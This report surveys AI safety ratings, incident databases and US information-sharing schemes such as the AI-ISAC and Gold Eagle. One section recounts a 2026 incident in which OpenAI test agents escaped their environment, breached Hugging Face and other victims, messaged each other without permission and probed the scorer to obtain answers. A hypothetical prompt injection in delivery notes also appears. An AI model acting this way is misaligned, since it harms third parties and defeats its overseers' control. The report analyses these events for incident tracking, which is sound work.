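The industry consortium MLCommons tests models with AILuminate, which sends each one about 12,000 hidden prompts on twelve kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, and uses other AI models to judge the answers. The middle grades depend on how a model compares with a set of reference models, much as BitSight's score depends on rank. The top grade requires bad answers to fewer than 0.1% of prompts, or fewer than 12 out of 12,000. If the judges wrongly flagged just 0.5% of good answers, a perfect model would get 60 bad marks and miss the top grade. Most of AILuminate measures what a model says to ordinary users rather than its security. The part most useful to a security team is a trial version for jailbreaks, which MLCommons added in October 2025 and which compares each model's answers with and without an attack.

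The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, both non-profits, rate AI companies mainly on what they publish. The Institute's AI Safety Index also uses a survey of the companies and other people's test results. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight developers on 35 indicators, and the best grade was a C+. SaferAI scores how well developers manage risk, from identifying dangers to assigning responsibility for them. In July 2025, Anthropic scored highest, at 35%.

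| Rating | What it rates | Access | Main funding | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Developers' safety practices | Public material and a company survey | Donations | December 2025 |
| SaferAI | Developers' risk management | Published documents | Grants and donations | July 2025 |
| AILuminate | Models' answers to test prompts | Ordinary use of the model | Member organisations, many of them AI companies | Version 1.0, December 2024; jailbreak trial, October 2025 |
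| BitSight | Companies' exposed systems, not their models | The open internet | Subscribers and investors | Method of January 2026 |

The two ratings of developers disagree in places, as BitSight and RiskRecon did about the university. In July 2025, the Institute graded Google DeepMind above Meta, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. Both organisations publish their criteria, so readers can at least look for the reason.

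Neither set of grades can be checked against outcomes the way Marsh McLennan checked BitSight's scores. That study needed thousands of companies and several hundred incidents to find a fairly clear pattern. Eight developers are too few for any statistical test to show that a C+ company causes less harm than a D company, even if the grades were perfect. Buyers should treat the grades as expert opinion about good practice. A rating of models, or of the thousands of companies that use them, could eventually be checked against outcomes, but only if someone recorded the failures and the model version behind each one.

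### When the rated party pays, and when someone else does

Credit ratings are the best-documented example of what can go wrong. Investors paid for them until the 1970s. After that, bond issuers increasingly paid, and an issuer that disliked one agency's likely grade could go to another. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of those that received it in 2006, 83% were eventually downgraded. The conflict of interest contributed to this, as did the agencies' models, which badly underestimated how many borrowers would default at the same time.

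An AI developer that paid for its own rating would have as much influence over the rater as a bond issuer has over a credit rating agency, and perhaps more. Thousands of companies issue bonds, but only a handful develop frontier AI, so losing one client could cost an AI rater a large part of its income.

BitSight's arrangement avoids some of this, because much of its revenue comes from customers who want to assess other organisations. But it creates different problems. Outsiders cannot easily check scores that only subscribers see. A rater that sells warnings also has little reason to avoid giving too many, since customers notice a missed breach far more readily than a false alarm. Investors do not always want accurate ratings either. A fund that holds a bond may prefer no downgrade to a correct one that forces it to sell.

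MLCommons's members include companies whose models it tests, and these companies help to design the tests. Keeping the prompts hidden stops a member from preparing its model for them, but the member can still argue for testing easier hazards or for a more generous grading scale.

The Future of Life Institute takes no fee from the companies it grades, but it campaigns for AI regulation, and low grades support its case. In 2023 it organised the open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The outside panel limits the Institute's influence over the grades, although the Institute chooses the panel and the indicators. Sceptical readers can check the evidence it publishes for each indicator instead of relying on the letter grade.

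## Counting incidents: from Verizon's breach report to AI incident data

Marsh McLennan could check BitSight's scores only because it had a record of which clients had suffered an attack. Verizon compiles a much larger record for its yearly *Data Breach Investigations Report*. The report counts incidents, meaning events that compromised a system or caused harm, rather than flaws that could do so. Several bodies collect reports of AI incidents, but none yet seems to publish regular statistics drawn from many organisations' private cases.

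### How a case becomes a statistic

The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 incidents at organisations in 145 countries. Verizon classes more than 22,000 of them as breaches, meaning an unauthorised party definitely obtained data. Some cases come from Verizon's investigators and from public disclosures. The rest come from almost one hundred contributors, who leave out anything that could identify a victim.

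Contributors keep their records in different ways, so in 2010 Verizon developed a common format, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS), as it explains in *VERIS Framework Enables the Sharing of Security Incident Data Across the Globe*. Some contributors use VERIS themselves, and Verizon converts the others' data. A record answers four questions, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Mapping Methodology* lists:

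- Actor: whose actions affected the assets?
- Action: what did they do?
- Asset: what did they affect?
- Attribute: how did they affect it?

Suppose a criminal gang tricks a clerk at the retailer into revealing a password and uses it to copy the customer list. The actor is an outside criminal group. The actions are "Social" and "Hacking", two of the seven action categories in VERIS. The assets are the clerk and the customer database, and the attribute affected is confidentiality. Because one breach can involve several actions, the percentages in a chart can add up to more than 100%. In Verizon's example, five breaches that each involve three kinds of action add up to 300%.

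Software then checks each record against the format's rules, and Verizon's team cleans the data and discusses problems with the contributors. They repeat this every night for about two months. An incident normally needs at least seven coded details to enter the analysis, though Verizon makes exceptions for confirmed breaches and for attacks that flood a service with traffic. If a detail is unknown, Verizon leaves the incident out of the sample for that detail.

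Duplicates are a problem for any pooled count. The retailer's forensic firm and its insurer might both report the theft of the customer list, and unless someone removes one report, the best-investigated breaches will be counted twice. Anonymity makes duplicates harder to spot. An analyst can compare dates, industries and methods, but two hospitals that the same gang attacked in the same month may look like one case. Verizon says it could not match private information about a famous breach to its own dataset because the dataset is anonymous.

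### What the margin of error leaves out

Verizon gives a maximum margin of error of 0.9 percentage points for breaches and 0.7 for incidents. It slants the ends of the bars in its charts to show the uncertainty, gives no percentages for samples of fewer than 30 cases and does not analyse samples of fewer than five. These precautions account for random error but don't correct for bias in the kinds of case that contributors see.

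Verizon admits that it is more likely to hear about publicly disclosed breaches than classified ones, and that ransomware may be overrepresented because so many examples are available. It also looks for patterns in the whole dataset, so it has no separate data on which to test them.

Comparisons between years need particular care. The 2025 edition covered 12,195 breaches, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025), so the number rose by about 80% in a year. But Verizon had found more contributors and started collecting more cases in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns, so the increase is poor evidence that breaches became more common.

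Changing the categories can have a similar effect. The share of breaches that began with stolen or abused credentials fell from 22% to 13%. In the same year, Verizon added "pretexting", in which an attacker wins the victim's trust with an invented story, to its list of ways a breach can begin. Without that addition the share would have been 16%, so the new category accounts for a third of the fall. Attackers still abused credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches.

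Readers also mistake these shares for probabilities. Ransomware was present in 48% of the breaches, but Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk expert who wrote an appendix to the report, warns that this doesn't mean an organisation has a 48% chance of being hit. If 2% of retailers suffer a breach in a year (an invented figure) and 48% of those breaches involve ransomware, a retailer's chance of a ransomware breach that year is about 1%. The breach rate has to come from another source, because Verizon's data leave out organisations that had no breach. Someone making a FAIR estimate can use the report to see what kinds of attack to expect, but not to estimate how many there will be.

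### What Verizon's data show about AI

Most of Verizon's AI findings are about attackers and employees who use AI. The median attacker sought AI help with 15 techniques, and some sought it with as many as 40 or 50. The typical piece of AI-assisted malware did a job that 55 known examples already did. Such counts can include only attackers whose requests to a model someone else can read. They miss attackers who run open models on private computers, who may well be more skilled than average.

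Forty-five percent of employees regularly used AI on their work devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and 67% of AI users did so through accounts their employer did not control. Source code was the type of data employees most often sent to AI services in violation of company rules. Research and technical documents were involved in 3.2% of these violations.

None of the report's headline findings counts attacks on AI systems, and VERIS would need some adjustment to record them well. For example, the customer who hides an instruction in a delivery note gets a wrong $50 refund from the retailer's late-orders agent. The actor is an outsider who wants money, and the attribute is integrity, since the agent made a payment it should not have made. The action is harder to classify because "Social" covers attempts to influence people, but the customer influenced a model. One coder might choose "Hacking"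 and another "Social", and a later chart would then show a difference between their employers that came only from the coding.

A record designed for AI incidents would also need to list the model version, the tools the agent could use, and the number of failed attempts, which insurers need for pricing.

### What contributors and Verizon gain

Verizon's contributors include direct competitors, such as the cyber insurers Coalition and Cowbell. They don't have to reveal their customers to each other, and each learns about attacks that its own customers did not suffer. They also get publicity. Tenable says its research "enriched" the 2026 report, on a page that also recommends exposure management, a kind of product Tenable sells. The Center for Internet Security treats the findings as evidence that the CIS Controls and Benchmarks defend against the most common attacks.

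Verizon gives the report away but sells security services, and the report's web page features a customer's success story. Anyone who reproduces a figure must name Verizon when crediting the report. Verizon also does paid forensic investigations, so it competes with some of the firms that send it cases, which makes the anonymity rules more important to those firms.

The same arrangement is less attractive to an AI developer. A retailer's breach is one of 22,000 cases in Verizon's dataset, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a detail such as the kind of product involved may be enough to identify one. Developers might still take part, since Anthropic contributed to the 2026 report and Verizon thanks two Anthropic staff as research partners. But a report on failures of the developers' own models would require more sensitive information than one on criminals who use them.

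### Two sources and no true rate

Even if the developers agreed, their data would be hard to combine with data from other organizations. In a hypothetical example, a developer reports 400 incidents, of which 60% are misuse, meaning someone deliberately used a model to do harm. An insurer reports 100, of which only 20% are misuse, because most of its claims come from mistakes by customers' AI agents.

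Pooling the cases gives 240 + 20 = 260 misuse incidents out of 500, or 52%. Averaging the two sources' percentages gives 40%. Verizon does something like this averaging with data such as vulnerability scans, where it tries to weight each organisation equally so that the largest does not dominate.

Neither figure is the real-world rate. If the developer improves its monitoring and reports 4,000 incidents with the same mix, the pooled share rises to 59%, even though the real-world rate has not changed. The average stays at 40%, but only because the analyst gives the insurer's 100 cases the same total weight as the developer's 4,000.

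A margin of error would not show how far 52% could be from the true share of misuse. It would be about 4 percentage points for a random sample of 500 incidents, but these incidents are not a random sample. Suppose 10,000 incidents happened and 3,000 were misuse. The reports are consistent with those totals if the developer noticed 8% of the misuse and about 2% of everything else, while the insurer heard of less than 1% of the misuse and slightly more than 1% of the rest. With other detection rates, the reports are equally consistent with 7,000 misuse incidents, so the true share could be 30% or 70%.

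In principle, we can estimate the true totals from the incidents that appear on both lists. If the two lists are independent, the total number of incidents of one kind is roughly the product of the two counts divided by the number of matches. Suppose the developer's 240 misuse incidents and the insurer's 20 have two in common. The estimated total is then 240 × 20 / 2 = 2,400. If the developer's 160 other incidents and the insurer's 80 have eight in common, the estimate for those is 160 × 80 / 8 = 1,600, and misuse makes up 60% of all incidents.

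If four misuse incidents matched instead of two, that share would drop to 43%. Serious incidents are also more likely to reach both lists, which makes the estimated totals too low. The method works only if an analyst can recognise the same incident in both lists, and anonymity makes that difficult. A trusted body could give each incident a number before removing the names. Until one does, it is probably better to publish each source separately and follow it over time, noting any change in how its cases are found.

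### Where AI incident data come from

Two public collections of AI incidents rely mainly on news reports. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, takes submissions from anyone, and its editors group reports of the same event under one number. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that automatically gathers news articles and sorts them into events.

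MITRE's AI Incident Sharing, which opened in 2024, takes reports from organisations and shares them in anonymised form. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2025, its members agreed to exchange information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities, mainly to warn each other. Several developers also publish threat reports about people they have caught misusing their models.

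| Collection | Source of cases | Verification | Who can see the cases | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, mostly news reports | Human editors | Everyone | Searchable list of numbered incidents |
| OECD monitor | News articles | Mostly automatic sorting | Everyone | Searchable events and trend charts |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Organisations that choose to report | MITRE handles the reports | Participants, without names | No known public totals |
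| Frontier Model Forum exchange | Member companies | Members themselves | Members | No known public statistics |
| Developers' threat reports | A developer's own records | The same developer | Everyone | Selected cases |

The news-based collections are the easiest to check, because readers can trace each entry to its source. Their weakness is that journalists choose the cases. A chatbot that insults a customer makes a good story, but a company that loses $10,000 to wrong refunds may tell nobody. The OECD's count could double because there were twice as many incidents or because reporters became more interested in AI.

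Developers' threat reports, by contrast, can document a single case very well, because the developer can see what the attacker typed and often what the model answered. But the developer chooses which cases to publish and rarely says how many it left out, so ten published cases could be most of what it found or a tiny part.

MITRE's scheme is the closest to Verizon's model, because it can collect cases that never reach the news. Two years after the scheme opened, MITRE does not appear to have published any aggregate results, such as the number of reports or a breakdown by type of attack. Cunningham and Dotter's April 2026 account of the Secure AI project does not include a total for incidents submitted. Some submissions may have become ATLAS case studies.

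The silence may have a good reason. Under Verizon's rules, a scheme with fewer than 30 cases would publish no percentages, and in a small group even counts can expose a victim. HCA Healthcare is the only hospital company among the sixteen organisations that Cunningham and Dotter thank. If all the reports came from those sixteen, a line reading "healthcare: 1" would identify it. MITRE could still publish the total number of reports with little risk, so that outsiders would know whether the scheme is collecting anything.

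### The Hugging Face breach, seen from three sides

Statistics also depend on somebody finding out what happened in each case. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI's agents escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test, but nobody had told the agents to attack a real company.

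Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July and at first saw no connection. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the connection became clear on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Before then, a shared database could easily have listed these events as two separate incidents, one at OpenAI and one at Hugging Face with an unknown attacker. OpenAI (2026) made its involvement public on 21 July.

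Three groups then investigated. Hugging Face could examine its own servers, and Fortune (2026) reported Hugging Face's findings in July. OpenAI could examine everything on its side, with help from the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI also invited METR, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and METR worked with the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the results. The page counts below are from Fortune (2026).

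| | OpenAI's technical report | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Access | Its own systems, staff, models and training records | Six days on site, about 1,300 agent transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, talks with nine researchers |
| Period | May to July | Mainly 7 to 13 July |
| Main findings | What the agents reached, and which earlier alarms failed to stop them | About 1,200 agents communicated without permission; about 700 joined the attack |
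| Main limits | The company was investigating itself | Seven agreed questions, no access to the main model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information |

OpenAI gives the more complete account of the damage. Its agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI also admitted that in late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI took a compromised system offline, but the leaders handling that incident did not know the significance of the earlier messages. Testing resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

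No outside investigator has published a check of that part of the story. The agreement with METR excluded the earlier incidents in training, the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR also could not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. Other developers would need those answers to judge whether the same thing could happen to them.

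METR's work is most valuable for explaining why the agents acted as they did. In July, Fortune reported that the models were looking for the test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also calls attempts to look up solutions a primary driver, but adds that many agents continued after they had the right answer. METR read the agents' recorded reasoning and concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They wrongly believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. This matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them.

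The two August reports agree on much of the rest, but neither independently confirms the other. OpenAI drew on METR's work, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

METR's understanding also changed with its access. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 selected transcripts. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited it back twice and provided nearly 1,200, many of them new. The investigators learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was part of an agent's name. They had thought it was a stage of some project. To check whether the larger set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the set covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

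Three people could not read all this in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the findings, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to that model. METR found that the AI analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and in one case played down plainly deceptive behaviour. METR saw no sign that the analysts lied, but was not confident it would have noticed. A second analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check, although models from different companies may miss some of the same problems.

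METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and editing decisions. It stands by its conclusions and says that OpenAI removed nothing important to them beyond what the report notes. Readers cannot check this because they cannot see what OpenAI removed.

Anyone adding the breach to a database would still have to decide how many incidents to count it as. The agents compromised Hugging Face and OpenAI itself, took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service, and used someone's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. That is one incident if the database counts by cause and four if it counts by victim. A database should record both numbers, because an insurer would want the count by victim and a developer trying to fix its model would want the count by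 cause.

METR had been asking for a more regular process before its investigation began. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. That would improve the cases in a shared database. But the company would still choose whom to invite and what to show them, unless the investigator had a right of access like the one the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash. OpenAI set the dates for METR's investigation and agreed the questions, and METR could not have started without its consent.

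## Exchanging warnings and coordinating fixes

A company under attack needs a warning within hours, and often a fix that only somebody else can write. In the United States, many warnings come from Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), membership bodies through which organisations exchange threat information, usually within one sector such as banking, water or healthcare. Clearing-houses help get flaws fixed by collecting reports from many sources, removing duplicates, checking the reports and passing them to those who can write the fixes. The US government has promised an ISAC for AI, and in July 2026 it opened a clearing-house called Gold Eagle for software flaws found with AI.

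### From one member's report to everyone's alert

Suppose the retailer notices that someone has been hiding instructions in delivery notes, and that its late-orders agent has paid three wrong refunds. Its security team sends its sector's ISAC the hidden text, the accounts that submitted it and the time of each attempt. An analyst checks that the report makes sense, looks for similar ones, removes the names of the retailer and its customers, and marks the alert to show how far members may pass it on. Many ISACs use the Traffic Light Protocol for this. Recipients may not pass on an alert marked red, but anyone may publish one marked clear.

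The ISAC sends the alert as text for people to read and often also as data that security tools can load automatically. In it, the ISAC might advise members to search recent delivery notes for a certain phrase and to have a person approve refunds in the meantime. If two other retailers find the phrase, they tell the ISAC, and the analyst updates the alert. Members send questions for the first retailer through the analyst, so they don't learn the retailer's name.

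Keeping the retailer anonymous means leaving out details that would make the warning more useful. If the alert mentions an agent that can refund up to $50 for late parcels, other members know what to check, but a competitor may recognise whose agent it is.

Each report mostly helps members other than the one that sends it. If 40 retailers are equally likely to be hit first, each can expect to receive 39 warnings for every one it sends. Every retailer benefits from this exchange, but one that never reports still receives the others' warnings. Members therefore need some confidence that the others will report too, and that nobody will leak a report to a journalist or use it to win over a customer.

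The retailer's lawyers also worry that a customer might sue because the report contained personal data, that a regulator might use it as evidence, or that competitors who swap information might face an antitrust claim. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called CISA 2015, but separate from the cybersecurity agency CISA) deals with much of this. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the Act protects companies from liability when they share information about threats, monitor networks or put defences in place. It also gives them antitrust protection, confidentiality and some protection from regulators. The liability protection doesn't cover the original failure, so a customer whose data leaked could still sue the retailer over the leak.

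### The AI-ISAC

President Trump's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share threat information across critical infrastructure sectors such as energy and banking. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the National Cyber Director's office at the White House and the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector, so a bank and a hospital that use the same model could warn each other through one body.

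The information technology industry's own ISAC, IT-ISAC, objected to a separate ISAC for AI. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created separate ISACs for phishing or customised malware. Existing ISACs discuss AI threats and exchange what they learn through a national council. The government can already give them any information it has about these threats.

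This argument is persuasive when attackers use AI against ordinary networks, because a bank needs much the same defences against a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it. It is weaker for attacks on AI systems, because the provider that has to repair a jailbroken model may not belong to the ISACs for the victims' sectors. IT-ISAC also has an interest in the outcome, since a new body could compete with it for members. An AI group inside the existing network might work just as well, provided the frontier developers joined it.

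The government was still undecided in February 2026. Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, told reporters that a memo with several options was circulating among agencies and that he knew of no launch date. A private group was already using the name AI-ISAC. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that officials wanted to avoid duplicating what private groups already did. They also wanted to get the design right the first time, so that the industry would not feel it needed to build a parallel group later.

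The federal AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened since, but a White House task force on AI has taken up some of the same questions. On 12 November 2026 its members discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. They also considered how operators of critical infrastructure could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, points out that CISA has been missing from the public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators.

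### Gold Eagle, step by step

The government moved much faster on software flaws. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearing-house in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and CISA. The clearing-house is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, find and validate them, and help prioritise and distribute patches. Participation is voluntary for companies. The White House announced the clearing-house, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July and said it was already receiving reports.

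Take the memory bug in the open-source library that companies use to run language models. Suppose three banks scan the library with AI in the same week and all find the bug. CISA described the process in August, according to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Applied to the three banks, it would run roughly like this:

1. Each bank sends its report to Gold Eagle.
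2. Gold Eagle validates the reports, presumably by confirming that the file each bank supplies really triggers the bug.
3. It recognises that all three reports describe the same bug and removes the duplicates.
4. If the remaining report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case in the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE).
5. The banks and the library's maintainers can use VINCE to discuss the fix and when to publish it.

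The CERT Coordination Center developed the web platform VINCE, as its *Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE)* explains. The Center is part of the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University, and has coordinated disclosures for decades. Gold Eagle therefore adds a sorting stage in front of an existing system.

In July, officials described the order of these steps differently, with VINCE receiving reports first. Steptoe, a law firm, told clients that anyone could file a report there, even anonymously, and that VINCE would then refer it to Gold Eagle. CISA later told people with "traditional" reports to keep using VINCE, in guidance quoted in the Wiley alert. Under that guidance, a researcher who finds the memory bug by hand would report it to VINCE, while the banks would report it to Gold Eagle. Unless someone compares the reports sent to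 each, the maintainers could still hear about the same bug twice.

Gold Eagle uses AI to make software safer, and its published description does not cover the behaviour of AI models. The memory bug qualifies because it is an ordinary coding mistake, even though it is in an AI library. The jailbreak that works on three hosted models doesn't fit nearly as well. CISA's wider disclosure programme might suit it better. The legal definition of a vulnerability in CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* includes any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help defeat a security control, and a researcher could argue that a model's trained refusals are such a control. But if the jailbreak became a case in VINCE, someone would still have to decide what counts as a fix.

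### Who runs it, and who trusts it

The Treasury houses Gold Eagle, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that, at the launch, the administration did not specify which agency would oversee daily operations, how it would protect sensitive data or how Gold Eagle would fit with CISA's existing programmes. Officials also did not name the participating companies, although Anthropic had said it would take part. CISA has since said it helps to run Gold Eagle.

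There was some reason to choose the Treasury, since large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, Anthropic's powerful model for finding flaws, but critics think it was a mistake. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that researchers and software makers have built up decades of trust with the CERT Coordination Center and know the people at CISA. She thinks the Treasury has neither those relationships nor the mission. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, noted that Congress had given this role to CISA. He would rather restaff the agency, which has lost many employees and frozen many of its partnerships.

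Reporting is voluntary, so it depends heavily on trust. In June the administration forced Anthropic to take Mythos and another model offline over security worries, then relaxed the order weeks later. After that, a developer may hesitate to tell the same government about a serious weakness. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, said there is little detail on how the government would protect companies that report. He thinks companies will be most reluctant to report when a flaw has no fix yet, which is when other users would most need to know.

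A clearing-house is also an attractive target for attackers. Moussouris says a hacker has little reason to break into a thousand projects when one database holds their unfixed flaws. In July officials were still building a way to pass flaws to those who need them without leaks. The longer each flaw stays in the database, the greater the danger. Moussouris says the CERT Coordination Center doesn't have the funding for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months for review. More analysts would therefore speed up fixes and make the database less attractive to attackers.

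### How much it could speed up repairs

Practitioners often object that fixing flaws has always been harder than finding them. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (2026), Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says every team he has worked with already had more repairs to do than it could complete. He argues that coordination does not provide more engineers or more hours when systems can be down for updates.

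An example with invented numbers shows how serious this objection is. Each month, the maintainers of several open-source projects have 1,500 hours between them and receive 1,000 reports, which describe 300 real and distinct flaws. Reading a report takes an hour and fixing a flaw takes five. If they read everything, they have 500 hours left and fix 100 flaws. If a clearing-house sends them only 300 reports, one for each flaw, they have 1,200 hours left and fix 240. That is more than twice as many, but they still fall behind by 60 flaws a month.

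If better AI tools then double the number of reports and real flaws, the maintainers cannot read all 2,000 reports on their own. With the clearing-house they read 600 and fix 180, which leaves 420 flaws open. So a clearing-house can prevent a great deal of wasted work while the backlog of open flaws still grows each month. At that point its main value is telling the maintainers which 180 flaws to fix. Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, called in August for "ruthless prioritization".

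The saving may also come from removing duplicate reports rather than from validation, where the government expected it. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, thinks worrying about validation is a bit outdated, because people who use Mythos and similar models have become much better at separating real flaws from false ones. Removing duplicates could become more important as more people point similar models at the same popular code. Gold Eagle hopes to prevent some duplication by coordinating who scans what. Moussouris points out that this works only for those who take part, since researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they want. She thinks Gold Eagle could more realistically coordinate the government's own scanning.

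After a fix is written, users still have to install it. Attackers often strike before users can do so. The security firm Mandiant said in March that patches arrived an average of seven days after working attack code. A factory may be unable to shut down its machines for an update. Lorenc thinks the government has an important role in telling such users what to do about a flaw, and officials may know which industries foreign hackers are targeting. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, expects small operators such as local governments to benefit most, because they often can't research a flaw themselves.

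Gold Eagle does not appear to have published any results, such as how many reports it has received or how many flaws developers have fixed because of them. Moussouris wanted it to record a baseline in its first weeks, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". The number of reports received would mainly reflect the volume of AI scanning. The most useful figure would probably be the time from report to fix for Gold Eagle's cases, compared with the time for similar flaws reported directly to maintainers.

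### The industry's own efforts

Companies had started several similar projects before Gold Eagle opened. The table compares Gold Eagle with three of them, using Cybersecurity Dive's account of the launch and the reporting on Glasswing's results.

| Effort | Who controls it | Members | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | The Treasury, with CISA and the Pentagon | Not public, apart from Anthropic | Validated reports; no known totals |
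| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Organisations that Anthropic admits | At least 129,000 verified flaws by July 2026, according to Anthropic |
| Akrites | Linux Foundation | Backers include Anthropic and Microsoft | Help with finding and handling flaws in open-source software |
| Athena | Chainguard | Partners include Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase | Coordination of flaws in open-source software |

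Glasswing mainly produces flaw reports. Its members search for flaws with models that Anthropic does not give everyone, so the company decides who can use them. Akrites and Athena are closer to Gold Eagle because they deal with flaws after someone finds them. IBM and Red Hat have launched a similar project called Lightwell.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, led by Nvidia, shares tools rather than flaw reports. According to the Wiley alert, these tools help users find vulnerabilities, judge whether attackers could exploit them, write safer code and manage patches. They cover AI agents as well as ordinary software, so the Alliance works on both securing AI and using AI for security. Microsoft runs its own effort, EXTRA. Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft all know a great deal about AI security, but they also sell AI products. Customers may reasonably wonder whether these companies would share flaws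 in their own products as quickly as flaws in other companies' products.

Having several clearing-houses can undo part of the benefit of having one. If the three banks each reported the memory bug to a different clearing-house (Gold Eagle, Akrites and Athena), none would have duplicates to merge, and the maintainers would get three well-checked reports of the same bug. Lorenc expects the organisers to agree on a flowchart of whom to tell and in what order. Stamos thinks the private sector is already doing the job well enough without a government clearing-house. But the private projects are led by companies and foundations that can choose which software to cover, and a water utility with old and unusual equipment may not be anyone's priority.

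The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure has also sought to preserve the legal protection that companies rely on when they share information. Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* reports that the Alliance was one of 35 groups, including the American Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce, that wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November 2026 to ask for a ten-year renewal of the 2015 Act.

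### Legal protection that keeps running out

Congress gave the 2015 Act a ten-year term, which ended on 30 September 2025. The protections lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and have since depended on short extensions attached to funding bills. One of these, in February 2026, lasted until 30 September. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the next moved the expiry date to 11 December. President Trump signed that bill on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, so the protections did not lapse again.

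A longer renewal has support from both parties, but Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has been the obstacle. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says he would support a longer renewal if it included an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the Act with the agency CISA, whose contacts with social media companies angered Paul.

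The House bypassed the committee by putting a renewal until 2035 into its annual defence bill, which it passed by 216 votes to 212 in July. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, that provision would also add a definition of AI and require the government to be able to share threat information in real time. The Senate did not take up its own version of the bill after a procedural vote failed in July. The main disputes, over the war with Iran and the size of the defence budget, are unrelated to information sharing.

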